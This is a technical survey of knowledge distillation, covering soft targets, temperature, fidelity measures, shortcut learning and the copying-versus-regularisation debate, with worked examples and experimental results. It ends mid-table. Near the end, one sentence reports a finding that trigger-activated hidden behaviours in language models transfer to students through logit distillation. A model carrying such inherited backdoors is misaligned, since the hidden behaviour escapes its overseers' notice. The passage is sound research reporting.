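# What knowledge distillation transfers from a teacher network to its student

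## Distillation, shortcuts and the terms for comparing two networks

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large and accurate, and takes a lot of computation to run. It may also be an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. The student is usually smaller, and is the only one put into use. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already compressed ensembles into single models before *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and usual form.

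In one of their speech recognition experiments, they trained ten networks of identical design, averaged the predictions, and distilled the average into a single network of the same size. A network of that size with ordinary training had a word error rate of 10.9%. The ensemble and the distilled network both had a rate of 10.7%.

A student network can score as well as its teacher without having learned the same thing. Two recognisers can each get 10.7% of words wrong but make their errors on different words, or on the same words for different reasons. Researchers still disagree about whether the teacher passes on its way of classifying, including its mistakes, or little more than a smoother training signal. The position paper *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a retained score alone should no longer be the default evidence that a distillation has succeeded.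 Any other evidence requires a way to compare two networks, and most of the terms for doing so come from the training procedure.

### The procedure

A network that classifies images computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In ordinary training, each image has a single correct label, and the training algorithm raises the probability of that class. Distillation also trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for all the classes, known as soft targets, or uses them in place of the label. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture labelled "cat" to which a teacher assigns 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. These soft targets give the student information that the label lacks, such as that this cat looks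 rather like a fox.

Good teachers are seldom so undecided. On handwritten digits, as Hinton and colleagues point out, a teacher may give one version of a 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another version the reverse. That difference is information about which 2s resemble which digits, but numbers so close to zero have almost no effect on training. Their remedy was to divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. If the teacher's logits are vᵢ, its softened probabilities are

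pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and higher values of T make the probabilities more even.

Training begins with a finished teacher and a set of inputs, the distillation data. The teacher processes each input, and the engineer can store the resulting logits, so that the teacher need not run again. The student processes the same input and produces logits zᵢ of its own, which the softmax turns into probabilities qᵢ at the same temperature. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, measures how far q is from p by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

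KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The distillation loss is zero when the teacher's and student's distributions are equal, and it grows when the student assigns little probability to a class that the teacher considers likely. The algorithm then adjusts only the student's weights. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

Where true labels exist, engineers often add a second term for them. With r for the probability that the student gives the correct class at temperature 1, and α for the weight on the teacher, the full loss is

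loss = α · T² · KL(p ‖ q) − (1 − α) · log r

The factor T² is needed because the gradients from the soft targets, which are the slopes used to adjust the weights, shrink roughly as 1/T². Without it, changing the temperature would also change the relative influence of the teacher and the labels. The formula is still in use. For example, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) applied it to classifiers for particle collisions in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, with α = 0.7 and T = 2. Studies of what the student learns from the teacher often drop the label term, because a student trained on labels can learn things that its teacher never supplied.

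### An example with three classes

Suppose the classes are cat, fox and truck, and the image shows a cat. The teacher's logits are 5, 1 and −6. A half-trained student's logits are 4, −2 and −2, so it classifies the image correctly but gives fox and truck the same probability.

| | Cat | Fox | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.00002 |
| Student, T = 1 | 0.995 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
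| Teacher, T = 4 | 0.698 | 0.257 | 0.045 |
| Student, T = 4 | 0.691 | 0.154 | 0.154 |

At temperature 1 the two rows are nearly alike, with a KL divergence (using natural logarithms) of only 0.023. At temperature 4 the student's mistake about the truck is easy to see, and the divergence is 0.083, or 1.32 after multiplication by T². The gradient that pushes the student's truck logit down rises from about 0.0025 to 0.44.

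At very high temperatures the loss turns into something simpler. The gradient of the KL term with respect to a student logit zᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. When T is large compared with the logits, exp(x) is close to 1 + x. If the logits of each network also average to zero on the input, as they do in this example, the gradient reduces to

(zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N T²)

where N is the number of classes. Up to a constant factor, that is the gradient of the squared difference between the two sets of logits. Raising the temperature therefore moves distillation towards plain matching of logits, with every class counting equally. In the example the scaled loss climbs from 1.32 at T = 4 to 3.69 at T = 20, on its way to a limit of 4.33, the sum of squared differences (26) divided by 2N.

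The value of giving every class equal attention depends on the student. The teacher's training hardly constrains its very negative logits, so they may be noise, but they may also hold useful information. Hinton and colleagues found that all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well on digits when the student had 300 or more units in each of its two hidden layers. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better, which suggests that a very small student benefits from ignoring part of its teacher's output.

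### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a network's top answer is correct. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) stressed this distinction in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* because much of the earlier literature had treated a student's higher accuracy as proof that it had copied its teacher more closely. But a perfect copy has exactly its teacher's accuracy, so a student that outscores its teacher must differ from it on some inputs.

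In self-distillation, the student and teacher have the same architecture, so the student would reproduce the teacher exactly if it had the teacher's weights. If the student still differs from the teacher after training, lack of capacity cannot be the reason.

Later work has continued to find that a student's accuracy need not track its agreement with the teacher. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compared four teacher–student pairs on small photographs. The benefit of distillation varied from pair to pair, but agreement with the teacher stayed about the same. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites similar findings for language models, where a student can be accurate without agreeing closely with its teacher.

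Two measures of fidelity recur. Agreement is the share of n test inputs on which teacher and student give the same top answer:

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[teacher's top class on xᵢ = student's top class on xᵢ]

Here 1[…] equals one when the statement in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The other measure is the mean KL divergence, at temperature 1, from the teacher's probabilities to the student's:

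mean KL = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(p(xᵢ) ‖ q(xᵢ))

Higher agreement and lower divergence both mean higher fidelity. For the cat picture, agreement counts a full match because both networks put cat first, while the divergence of 0.023 reflects some of the confusion between fox and truck. Divergence also depends on confidence, so a student that ranks every class in the same order as its teacher, but with less confidence, still has a divergence above zero.

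### Why agreement needs a baseline

Neither number is very informative alone, and agreement is especially easy to misread. Two networks with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if they are unrelated. The first errs on 25% of inputs and the second on 5%, so their errors together cover at most 30% of inputs, and both networks give the correct answer on the rest.

Stanton and colleagues, who gave this example, add a third network with 55% accuracy. It can agree with the 95% network on at most 60% of inputs, because both can be right on at most 55% and both wrong on at most 5%. Anyone who treated agreement as a sign of copying would conclude that the 75% network was a better copy of the 95% network than the 55% network was, although neither is a copy.

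The floor for agreement is even higher at the accuracies common in practice. If two classifiers with accuracies a and b make their errors independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of inputs. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, gives this share as 0.905 for two classifiers at 95%. If a student and teacher of that accuracy match in this way on 90% of inputs, their agreement is no evidence of transfer.

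Error consistency, a measure from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), corrects for agreement expected by chance. It takes the rate at which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, subtracts the rate expected by chance, and divides by one minus the expected rate, which is the largest the difference could be. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy would be expected to match on 90.5% of inputs by chance, so if they matched on 95%, they would score (0.95 − 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.47. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that the score cannot be high when the two accuracies are far apart, and that it is undefined when both classifiers are perfect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends the idea to the models' probabilities.

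This correction is not enough for distillation because it removes only the effect of accuracy. Two networks trained on the same images will tend to fail on the same blurred or mislabelled ones, even if neither copied the other. The comparison therefore needs an independent student, which is a network like the distilled student but trained without the teacher. If the distilled student is closer to the teacher than the independent student is, the difference may be due to transfer.

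In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) built their experiments around comparing the teacher with both a distilled student and an independent one. In one experiment, they computed heat maps of the image regions behind each network's answer and counted how often the teacher's map was closer to the distilled student's than to the independent student's. As a check, they repeated the count with two independent students, which should give about 50%. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) includes the baseline in its measure, reporting fidelity as the difference from a student trained on the same amount of data with labels alone.

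In a jet-tagging study, Agarwal and colleagues compared each distilled student with a baseline, the same student trained without a teacher. Across all 30 teacher-student pairs in their main experiment, distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. But their smallest network, with about a thousand parameters, was as far from its teacher with distillation as without it, so any resemblance between them came from the shared task and data.

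A distilled student might match its teacher better than an independent student does only because soft targets from any source make a network less overconfident, which would bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's without transferring anything specific to that teacher. To rule this out, Stanton and colleagues compare the student with one distilled in the same way from a different, independently trained teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, use two controls: an independent network that starts from the teacher's initial weights but sees the data in another order, and a student whose "teacher" assigns every class the same probability. They count knowledge as transferred only when the distilled student resembles the teacher significantly more than both controls do. They then measure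 the gain in agreement separately on inputs the teacher gets right and inputs it gets wrong, because a student that had only become more accurate would not be especially likely to repeat the teacher's errors.

### Shortcuts and the choice of data

Every measure so far depends on the inputs used to compute it. For example, if most of the cows in a set of training photographs stand on grass, a network can label them correctly by detecting grass. It will do well on new photographs of the same kind and fail on a cow on a beach. If every cow in the test photographs stands on grass, the grass detector will get the same score as a cow detector. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule a shortcut if it works on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The term also covers the feature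 behind the rule, here the grass, which other authors call a spurious correlation.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label and to neglect harder ones. A broad patch of green is probably easier to detect than the outline of a cow in any pose, so when both predict the label, a network is likely to rely on the green.

In distillation, a shortcut can be in the teacher's training data or in the distillation data. Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2023) explain in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* why the two data sets often differ. Someone who downloads a trained teacher seldom has access to its training data. The inputs they do have are likely to be fewer and to come from the student's intended application. These inputs need no labels, because the teacher supplies the targets, so it is tempting to use whatever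 is available. A small, specialised data set is more likely to leave several rules that fit equally well, so a student can match its teacher's outputs through a different mechanism, which roughly means that it depends on different factors of the input.

Suppose a teacher has learned to recognize cows by their shape from photographs taken in all sorts of places. An engineer then distils it on photographs from one farm, where every cow stands on grass and no other animal does. A student that detects grass can closely match the teacher's outputs on these photographs. It would also agree with the teacher on nearly 100% of new photographs from the farm, and an independent student trained on the farm's labels might well agree as often. Only photographs of cows in other places would show the difference between the student and its teacher.

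## The view that the student takes over the teacher's function

A student that detects grass can come close to the teacher's outputs on the farm photographs, but it probably cannot reproduce them exactly. A teacher that recognizes cows by shape will be slightly less sure of a cow half hidden behind a gate, and the student cannot tell from the amount of grass which cows are half hidden. To match the teacher on those cows too, the student would have to respond to shape. Researchers who think that distillation copies the teacher's function rely on such differences. The function is the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, including for inputs outside the distillation data.

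The idea is older than the term "distillation". Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, wanted to use ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers on devices as small as hearing aids, so they compressed each ensemble into a small, fast model. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, recall that the small networks had a thousandth of the parameters and were often as accurate as the ensembles. In the ideal case, they write, the student imitates its teacher perfectly and makes the same predictions and mistakes.

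Their own students were shallow networks for recognizing speech sounds. One with about 180 million parameters had an error rate of 23.6% after training on labels. When they instead trained a network of the same size on the averaged logits of nine deep networks, using the same recordings without the labels, the rate fell to 20.0%, close to the 19.5% of a single deep network. A shallow network could therefore represent the better function, but training on labels did not find it. The student still did worse than its teacher, the ensemble, which had an error rate of 18.5%.

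### Information in the wrong answers

Hinton and colleagues argued that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how a network of a different size could have the same knowledge. The difficulty goes away if the knowledge is the mapping from inputs to outputs. Much of that mapping is in the probabilities of wrong answers, such as fox and dog for the cat picture, because their ratios show how the teacher generalizes. According to the abstract of one of Hinton's talks, quoted by the machine-learning blog FastML, most of an ensemble's knowledge is in the relative probabilities of extremely improbable wrong answers. The idea remains standard. Fang and colleagues, for example, define what classical distillation transfers as the teacher's predictive distribution.

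Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a large teacher on images shifted by up to two pixels in every direction, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained on the labels of unshifted images made 146 errors. The same network made 74 when it was also trained on the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20. The student apparently gained some of the benefit of the shifted images without training on any. But the network that made 146 errors had no protection against overfitting, and soft targets from almost any source might have provided some.

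Their next test is harder to explain in that way. They removed every 3 from the distillation data, trained a student on the rest, and tested it on all ten digits. It made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of a 3, so it recognized most 3s without having trained on any. Most of the errors came from the bias for the class 3, a constant that the network adds to that class's logit for every image. Training without 3s had set this bias much too low. After Hinton and colleagues raised it by 3.5, the student made 109 errors, only 14 of them on 3s, so it got 98.6% of the 3s right.

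The student could do this because the teacher's output for every image of a 2, 5 or 8 included a probability for 3. The student learned from thousands of these probabilities what makes an image more or less like a 3. An independent student trained on the labels of the same images would have learned only to avoid the answer 3.

The 98.6% is somewhat optimistic, because the experimenters chose the correction that gave the best result on the test set. The correction also raised the number of errors on the other nine digits from 73 to 95. A more extreme version of the experiment also worked, though less well. With only 7s and 8s in the distillation data, the student misclassified 47.3% of the test set, which fell to 13.2% after a similar correction to the biases for those two digits.

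If the information is in the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong classes, distillation should transfer less when there are few classes. *Subclass Distillation* (2020) includes a test with only two classes, the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9, so the soft targets amount to one number per image. A student trained on labels had an error rate of 1.57%, and ordinary distillation reduced it to 1.23%. When the teacher divided the two classes into ten subclasses of its own and the student matched those, the student's error rate fell to 0.93%, compared with 0.73% for the teacher.

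### Distillation as function matching

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, drew practical conclusions from this view. If the aim is to match two functions, the training images are just points at which to compare them. The comparison is valid only if teacher and student process the same input, and more points are better. Their recipe, which uses no labels, therefore gives both networks the same crop of each photograph, adds blends of two photographs, and trains the student for far longer than usual.

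This rules out the common practice of storing one set of teacher outputs per photograph and training the student on varying crops of that photograph. Beyer and colleagues found that students trained this way matched their targets more closely but did worse on new images. With the full recipe, a student reached 80.30% accuracy on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection after 300 passes through the data, and 82.31% after 9,600. The teacher, which needs roughly ten times as much computation to run, had 83.0%. A network trained for just as long on labels instead of the teacher's outputs did significantly worse and began to overfit.

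Distillation can work even when the training images show none of the objects the teacher classifies. Beyer and colleagues used only photographs of food to distill a teacher that distinguishes 37 breeds of cats and dogs. The student then classified pets with roughly 30% accuracy, compared with about 3% for guessing. Soft labels such as "pug" or "Siamese" don't correctly describe a plate of food, so this result is hard to explain unless the student learned part of the teacher's function. Distilling with photographs of pets still worked much better.

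The ImageNet result is weaker evidence of copying because Beyer and colleagues measured accuracy, not fidelity. The benefit of long distillation may also be limited to vision. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that in language models, long distillation from an optimally chosen teacher only matches ordinary training on the same amount of text, and does worse with other teachers.

### Why a linear student recovers its teacher

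For the simplest classifiers, there is a mathematical argument that soft targets determine the student. Suppose the input x consists of m numbers and the teacher computes a single logit, z = w · x + b, answering "yes" if it is positive and "no" if it is negative. With yᵢ = 1 for yes and −1 for no, training on labels requires only that

yᵢ (w · xᵢ + b) > 0

for every example. These are inequalities, and if one classifier satisfies them, so do infinitely many others. Distillation requires instead that

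w · xᵢ + b = zᵢ

where zᵢ is the teacher's logit. Each example is now an equation in m + 1 unknowns, the m weights and b. As Ojha and colleagues point out, m + 1 independent examples leave a single solution. (They must be independent after a constant 1 has joined each input to stand for the bias.) The teacher's own weights solve the equations, so a student that solves them has the teacher's weights.

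For example, take a teacher with two inputs, weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5. An independent student with weights (0, −2) and bias 1 ignores the first input altogether, yet it gives the right answer on all three training examples:

| Input | Teacher's logit | Independent student's logit | Distilled student's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
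| (−1, 0), not in training | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

The teacher's logits on (0, 0) and (1, 0) differ by 2, which determines the weight on the first input. The two examples have the same label, so their labels don't determine that weight.

Solving the equations is one thing, and training by gradient descent on probabilities is another. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved what a linear student learns in that case. Their classifiers have no bias, so with d inputs there are d unknowns. The student's weights start at zero and training continues until the loss stops falling. If w* is the teacher's weight vector and the columns of the matrix X are the n training examples, the student's weights end at

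ŵ = w*, if n ≥ d

ŵ = X (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ w*, if n < d

With enough examples, the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher. With fewer examples, it learns the projection of the teacher's weights onto the space that the examples span. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights stay in that space. Phuong and Lampert also proved that an additional example never increases the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's, which is not guaranteed when training on labels.

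The case with too few examples matters for shortcuts. Without its bias, the teacher above has weights (2, −1) and gives a logit of 1 on the input (1, 1). If it is distilled on that input alone, the formula gives the student weights of (0.5, 0.5). The student matches the teacher exactly whenever the two features are equal, but on (0, 1) the teacher's logit is −1 and the student's is 0.5. If two features always vary together in the distillation data, as the shape of a cow and the grass do on the farm, the teacher's outputs do not show how it weighs one against the other. More photographs from the farm would not help a linear student, because they would add no new direction to the data.

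Phuong and Lampert showed experimentally that the training algorithm matters too. They used 100 images to distill a linear classifier that distinguished the digits 0 and 1 from 784 input pixels. They then made random changes to the student's weights that left its outputs on those images unchanged. The altered students matched the teacher just as well on the training images but generally disagreed with it more often on new digits, especially when the changes were larger.

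The proofs cover only linear classifiers and linear networks with several layers. Phuong and Lampert supposed that something similar holds for ordinary neural networks, and more recent evidence offers some support. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers on points with random labels, which a network can only memorize. They gave the student the teacher's soft targets for some of the points and tested it on the rest. In a small example with three classes, students trained on labels got about 30% of the remaining points right, no better than guessing, while distilled students got about 50%. Random labels have no pattern for a better-trained network to find, so a smoother training signal cannot explain the difference, and the extra information must have come from the teacher.

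Behrens and Zdeborová also found a counterpart to the linear threshold in networks with one hidden layer. The student's accuracy on the remaining points jumped once there were enough soft targets to determine the teacher. With fewer soft targets, the student fitted them but did not match the teacher elsewhere.

Another of their tasks was addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from zero at 113. Some teachers had memorized 3,830 sums without learning the rule. At a temperature of 10, where the soft targets carried the most detail, a student given enough of those sums got all the remaining memorized ones right. It also copied the teacher's failure to generalize, and was as inaccurate as the teacher on sums outside the teacher's training set. At a temperature of 0.1, where soft targets are almost the same as labels, the student's performance no longer depended on the teacher, and with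 enough data it could learn the rule the teacher had missed.

### Properties that nobody trained the student to copy

Ojha and colleagues looked for inherited properties in larger networks, mostly on ImageNet. They compared soft targets with matching the features in a middle layer of the teacher and with contrastive distillation, which pulls together the student's and teacher's representations of the same input and pushes apart those of different inputs. All their students also trained on labels, and the results are averages of two runs.

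The heat-map comparison used 5,000 test images and two pairs of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. With soft targets and with contrastive distillation, the distilled student's map resembled the teacher's significantly more often than the independent student's map did. Matching a middle layer had a smaller effect. The distilled student therefore tended to base its answer on the same part of the picture as the teacher, although its training included no heat maps.

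They next made adversarial images, which are photographs altered too slightly to notice but enough to change a network's answer. They computed the changes from the teacher's gradients, kept the roughly 85% of images that fooled it, and tested the students on them. The table shows the percentage that also fooled each student. ViT is a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another, and the other networks are convolutional.

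| Teacher and student | Independent | Soft targets | Middle layer | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 44.2 | 52.0 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| VGG19 to VGG11 | 62.3 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| VGG19 to ResNet-18 | 36.2 | 43.0 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| ViT to ResNet-18 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| VGG19 to VGG11, images made for another network | 69.0 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 70.6 |

The last row is a control. Images made to fool an unrelated network fooled the distilled students hardly more often than the independent one, so distillation did not simply make networks easier to fool. The effect also does not depend on higher accuracy. Ojha and colleagues distilled ResNet-18 students that were no more accurate than the independent one, and the teacher's adversarial images still fooled them more often. But the students inherited only part of the teacher's vulnerability, since about half of the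 images that fooled the ResNet-50 teacher did not fool them.

The test of colour invariance has the best controls. Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 teacher on photographs with random changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, then distilled it into students using photographs with normal colours. They altered the colours of 50,000 images and counted how often each network gave the same answer as before. The teacher gave the same answer on 92.5% of images and the independent student on 71.3%. Among the distilled students, the one trained on soft targets gave the same answer on 82.1%, the contrastive student on 79.5%, and the one that matched a middle layer on only 72.2%.

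Ojha and colleagues repeated the experiment with a control teacher, a ResNet-50 without the colour training. Its soft-target student scored 74.0% and its contrastive student 71.3%. About 8 of the 11 points that the first soft-target student gained therefore depended on its teacher's colour training. Soft targets made from the labels and random noise, without a teacher, increased invariance only marginally. The first soft-target student still closed only about half of the gap between the independent student and the teacher.

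The amount of transfer also depends on how heavily the loss weights the teacher. In another experiment, the teacher had learned from pictures in the style of random paintings, so it relied more on shape than on texture. Given pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, it classified them by shape in about 81% of the decisions that matched either. The independent student did so in 21%, and the distilled student did so in 26% with a low weight on the teacher and 50% with a high weight. On ordinary photographs, the teacher's accuracy was only 60.2%, and the student trained with the high weight reached 61.5%, compared with 70.0% for the independent student. One would expect a loss of accuracy if the student were copying this teacher.

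Transfer from a transformer to a convolutional network was weak in all of these tests. The ViT teacher's adversarial images fooled its distilled students about as often as the independent one, and the distilled students did not acquire its preference for shape. In a harder version of the colour test, the independent student's prediction stayed the same on 60.8% of images. Soft targets from the convolutional teacher raised this to 75.3%, while those from the transformer Swin-Tiny raised it only to 62.5%. Ojha and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two architectures learn a task. The linear argument assumes that the student can represent the teacher's function and that the training method finds it, and a difference in architecture may undermine both assumptions.

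### Images from outside the distillation data

If the student takes over the teacher's function, it should also agree with the teacher on kinds of images that were not used in distillation. Ojha and colleagues distilled VGG19 into ResNet-18 on ordinary photographs and measured agreement on altered ones. On sketches, the independently trained student agreed with the teacher 33.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% after distillation with soft targets and 40.5% after contrastive distillation. On silhouettes, soft targets raised agreement from 12.8% to 31.3% and contrastive distillation raised it to 37.8%, but matching a middle layer reduced it to 10.0%. When the teacher and student were both transformers, soft targets raised agreement on sketches from 51.4% to 56.9%, so distillation can also transfer properties from one transformer to another.

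On ordinary photographs, agreement between VGG19 and ResNet-18 rose only from 75.6% to 77.2%, which fits the low agreement that Stanton and colleagues found on familiar data. Ojha and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images leave more room for improvement. The gains on sketches and silhouettes are weaker evidence than the colour test because higher accuracy on such images could account for some of the gains.

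In a test with digits, the teacher learned from three sets: the original grey MNIST images, the same digits on coloured backgrounds, and digits pasted onto patches of photographs. The students had the same architecture and trained only on the grey digits. All of them got about 99% of those right, but they differed widely on the other two sets:

| | Independent | Soft targets | Middle layer | Contrastive |
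|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, coloured backgrounds | 72.9% | 91.8% | 97.1% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy, photograph backgrounds | 56.1% | 67.9% | 64.1% | 60.4% |
| Boundary score, grey digits | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.906 |
| Boundary score, coloured backgrounds | 0.416 | 0.671 | 0.798 | 0.473 |
| Boundary score, photograph backgrounds | 0.469 | 0.587 | 0.654 | 0.486 |

The boundary score measures how similarly two networks divide the space of images into classes. Ojha and colleagues chose three images at random and took the plane through them, on which every point is a blend of the three. They had the teacher and student classify the points on the plane, then computed how much the two networks' regions for each class overlapped. A score of 1 means the regions are identical, and each reported score is an average over 50 planes.

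On grey digits the independent student's boundaries were already close to the teacher's, so distillation had little to add. On coloured backgrounds the soft-target student scored much higher than the independent student, although it had trained on no colour images. The linear argument predicts this pattern, because many classifiers fit the labels of the grey digits and the teacher's outputs narrow the choice. The experiment has no control teacher trained on grey digits alone, so some of the improvement may be a general effect of soft targets. The scores are also well below 1.

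A similar experiment used four collections of photographs. The teacher trained on all four and the students on three. Soft targets raised the students' accuracy on the fourth collection from 54.3% to 71.8%, while changing it by little more than a percentage point on the other three.

This kind of transfer can be unwelcome. In a test with photographs of faces, a student took on some of its teacher's racial bias. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* cites findings that students inherit invariances and adversarial weaknesses unevenly. For language models, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that broad abilities can pass to students trained only on teacher-generated text, but that a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger transfers much more readily when the student learns from the teacher's logits.

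## The view that distillation mainly regularises the student

Students often outperform teachers with the same architecture, which would be impossible if they copied their teachers exactly. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained a network, then trained a second one with the same architecture, starting from new random weights, to match the first one's outputs. The second network usually made fewer errors on new images.

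The teacher could not have passed on accuracy it did not have, so some researchers think soft targets help the student mainly by acting as a regulariser. A regulariser is anything that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely and so helps it perform better on new data.

### Students that outperform identical teachers

Furlanello and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They used four sizes of DenseNet, a convolutional network, and did not soften the teacher's probabilities. The table shows error rates in percent.

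| Parameters | Teacher | Student | Student, labels added | Student, wrong answers shuffled | Student, confidence weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.68 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| 16.1 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.93 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| 22.4 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.50 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| 50.4 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.41 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

All four students did better than their teachers, and adding the true labels to their training reduced the benefit. The effect was less reliable on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes: five of eight students beat their teachers and three did slightly worse. Two language models also improved on their teachers, but only when they trained on the true text as well.

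The last two columns show tests of possible causes. The gradient for the correct class is almost the same as the label would give when the teacher is confident in that class, and smaller when the teacher is unsure. Distillation might therefore work simply by giving less weight to images the teacher is unsure about. To test this, Furlanello and colleagues trained students on labels alone and weighted each image by the teacher's highest probability. The error rate fell by only 0.1 percentage points on average, and it rose for the largest network.

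They also kept the teacher's highest probability for each image but shuffled the others at random, so that a cat might appear to resemble a truck. This reduced the error rate by 0.4 points on average, compared with 1.0 for the unaltered soft targets. About two fifths of the benefit therefore remained when the other probabilities no longer reflected similarities between classes, which fits regularisation, but the rest disappeared. The split is rough because chance has a large effect on these error rates. A second student of the smallest teacher, trained with a different random seed, had an error rate of 17.61% instead of 16.95%.

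### Soft targets as label smoothing

Label smoothing is an older regulariser that needs no teacher. It mixes the correct label with an even distribution over all K classes, so the target for each class is

(1 − α) · label + α · 1/K

The label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With distillation at temperature 1, the target becomes

(1 − α) · label + α · teacher's probability

For the earlier picture of a cat, with four classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing gives a target of 0.925 for cat and 0.025 for each of the other three animals. Distillation gives 0.972 for cat, 0.020 for fox, 0.006 for dog and 0.002 for rabbit. Both discourage the student from assigning cat a probability of 1. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, concluded that distillation is a form of label smoothing in which a network has learned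 how to smooth.

If a teacher mainly regularises its student, a bad teacher should help nearly as much as a good one. Yuan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with students that also trained on labels. MobileNetV2, a small network, reached 68.38% accuracy without a teacher. A fully trained ResNet-18 teacher raised this by 2.67 points. A ResNet-18 trained for only one pass over the data, which classified 15.48% of test images correctly, still raised it by 2.27 points. Using MobileNetV2 as the teacher also improved the more accurate ResNet-18 by 1.41 points.

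In one experiment, a formula replaced the teacher, giving the correct class a probability of 0.99 and dividing the rest equally among the other classes. These targets contain no information about which classes look alike, yet they raised MobileNetV2's accuracy by 2.50 points, almost as much as the real teacher did. Ordinary label smoothing raised it by only 0.94 points.

The results are less favourable to this account on harder data. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the real teacher helped more than the formula for all four networks tested. ResNet-50, for example, gained 0.68 points with the real teacher and 0.45 with the formula. The barely trained teacher is also more informative than it seems. Guessing would give 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so a network with 15% has learned something, perhaps including which broad groups of classes look alike.

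Yuan and colleagues also argue that distillation resembles label smoothing more closely at high temperatures, because the soft targets become almost uniform. But distillation applies the same temperature to the student, so the loss is zero only if the differences between the student's logits match the teacher's. Even at the temperatures of 20 or more that they used, the loss in their formula with 100 classes is lowest when the student's correct logit is 9.2 above all the others. Distillation is exactly equivalent to label smoothing only at temperature 1 and with a teacher that gives every class the same probability.

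### Self-distillation as repeated shrinking

Label smoothing does not explain why a student might benefit from a teacher that learned from the same labels. Mobahi and colleagues (2020) offered an explanation in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*. They analysed regression with a penalty on complicated solutions and found that each round of self-distillation strengthens the penalty's effect.

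A simple linear version shows how this works. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Linear algebra can divide the problem into independent components. For one component, let c be its size in the targets, s its strength in the training inputs and a the weight that the model gives it. The model's prediction is s·a, so the loss is

(c − s·a)² + λa²

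Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = s·c / (s² + λ), and the prediction is therefore

s·a = c · s² / (s² + λ)

The teacher reproduces only a fraction of the component. The student then treats this smaller prediction as its target and shrinks it by the same fraction again. After k rounds of training, including the teacher's, what remains is

c · [s² / (s² + λ)]ᵏ

With λ = 1, the remaining fractions are:

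| Strength of component (s²) | Teacher | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
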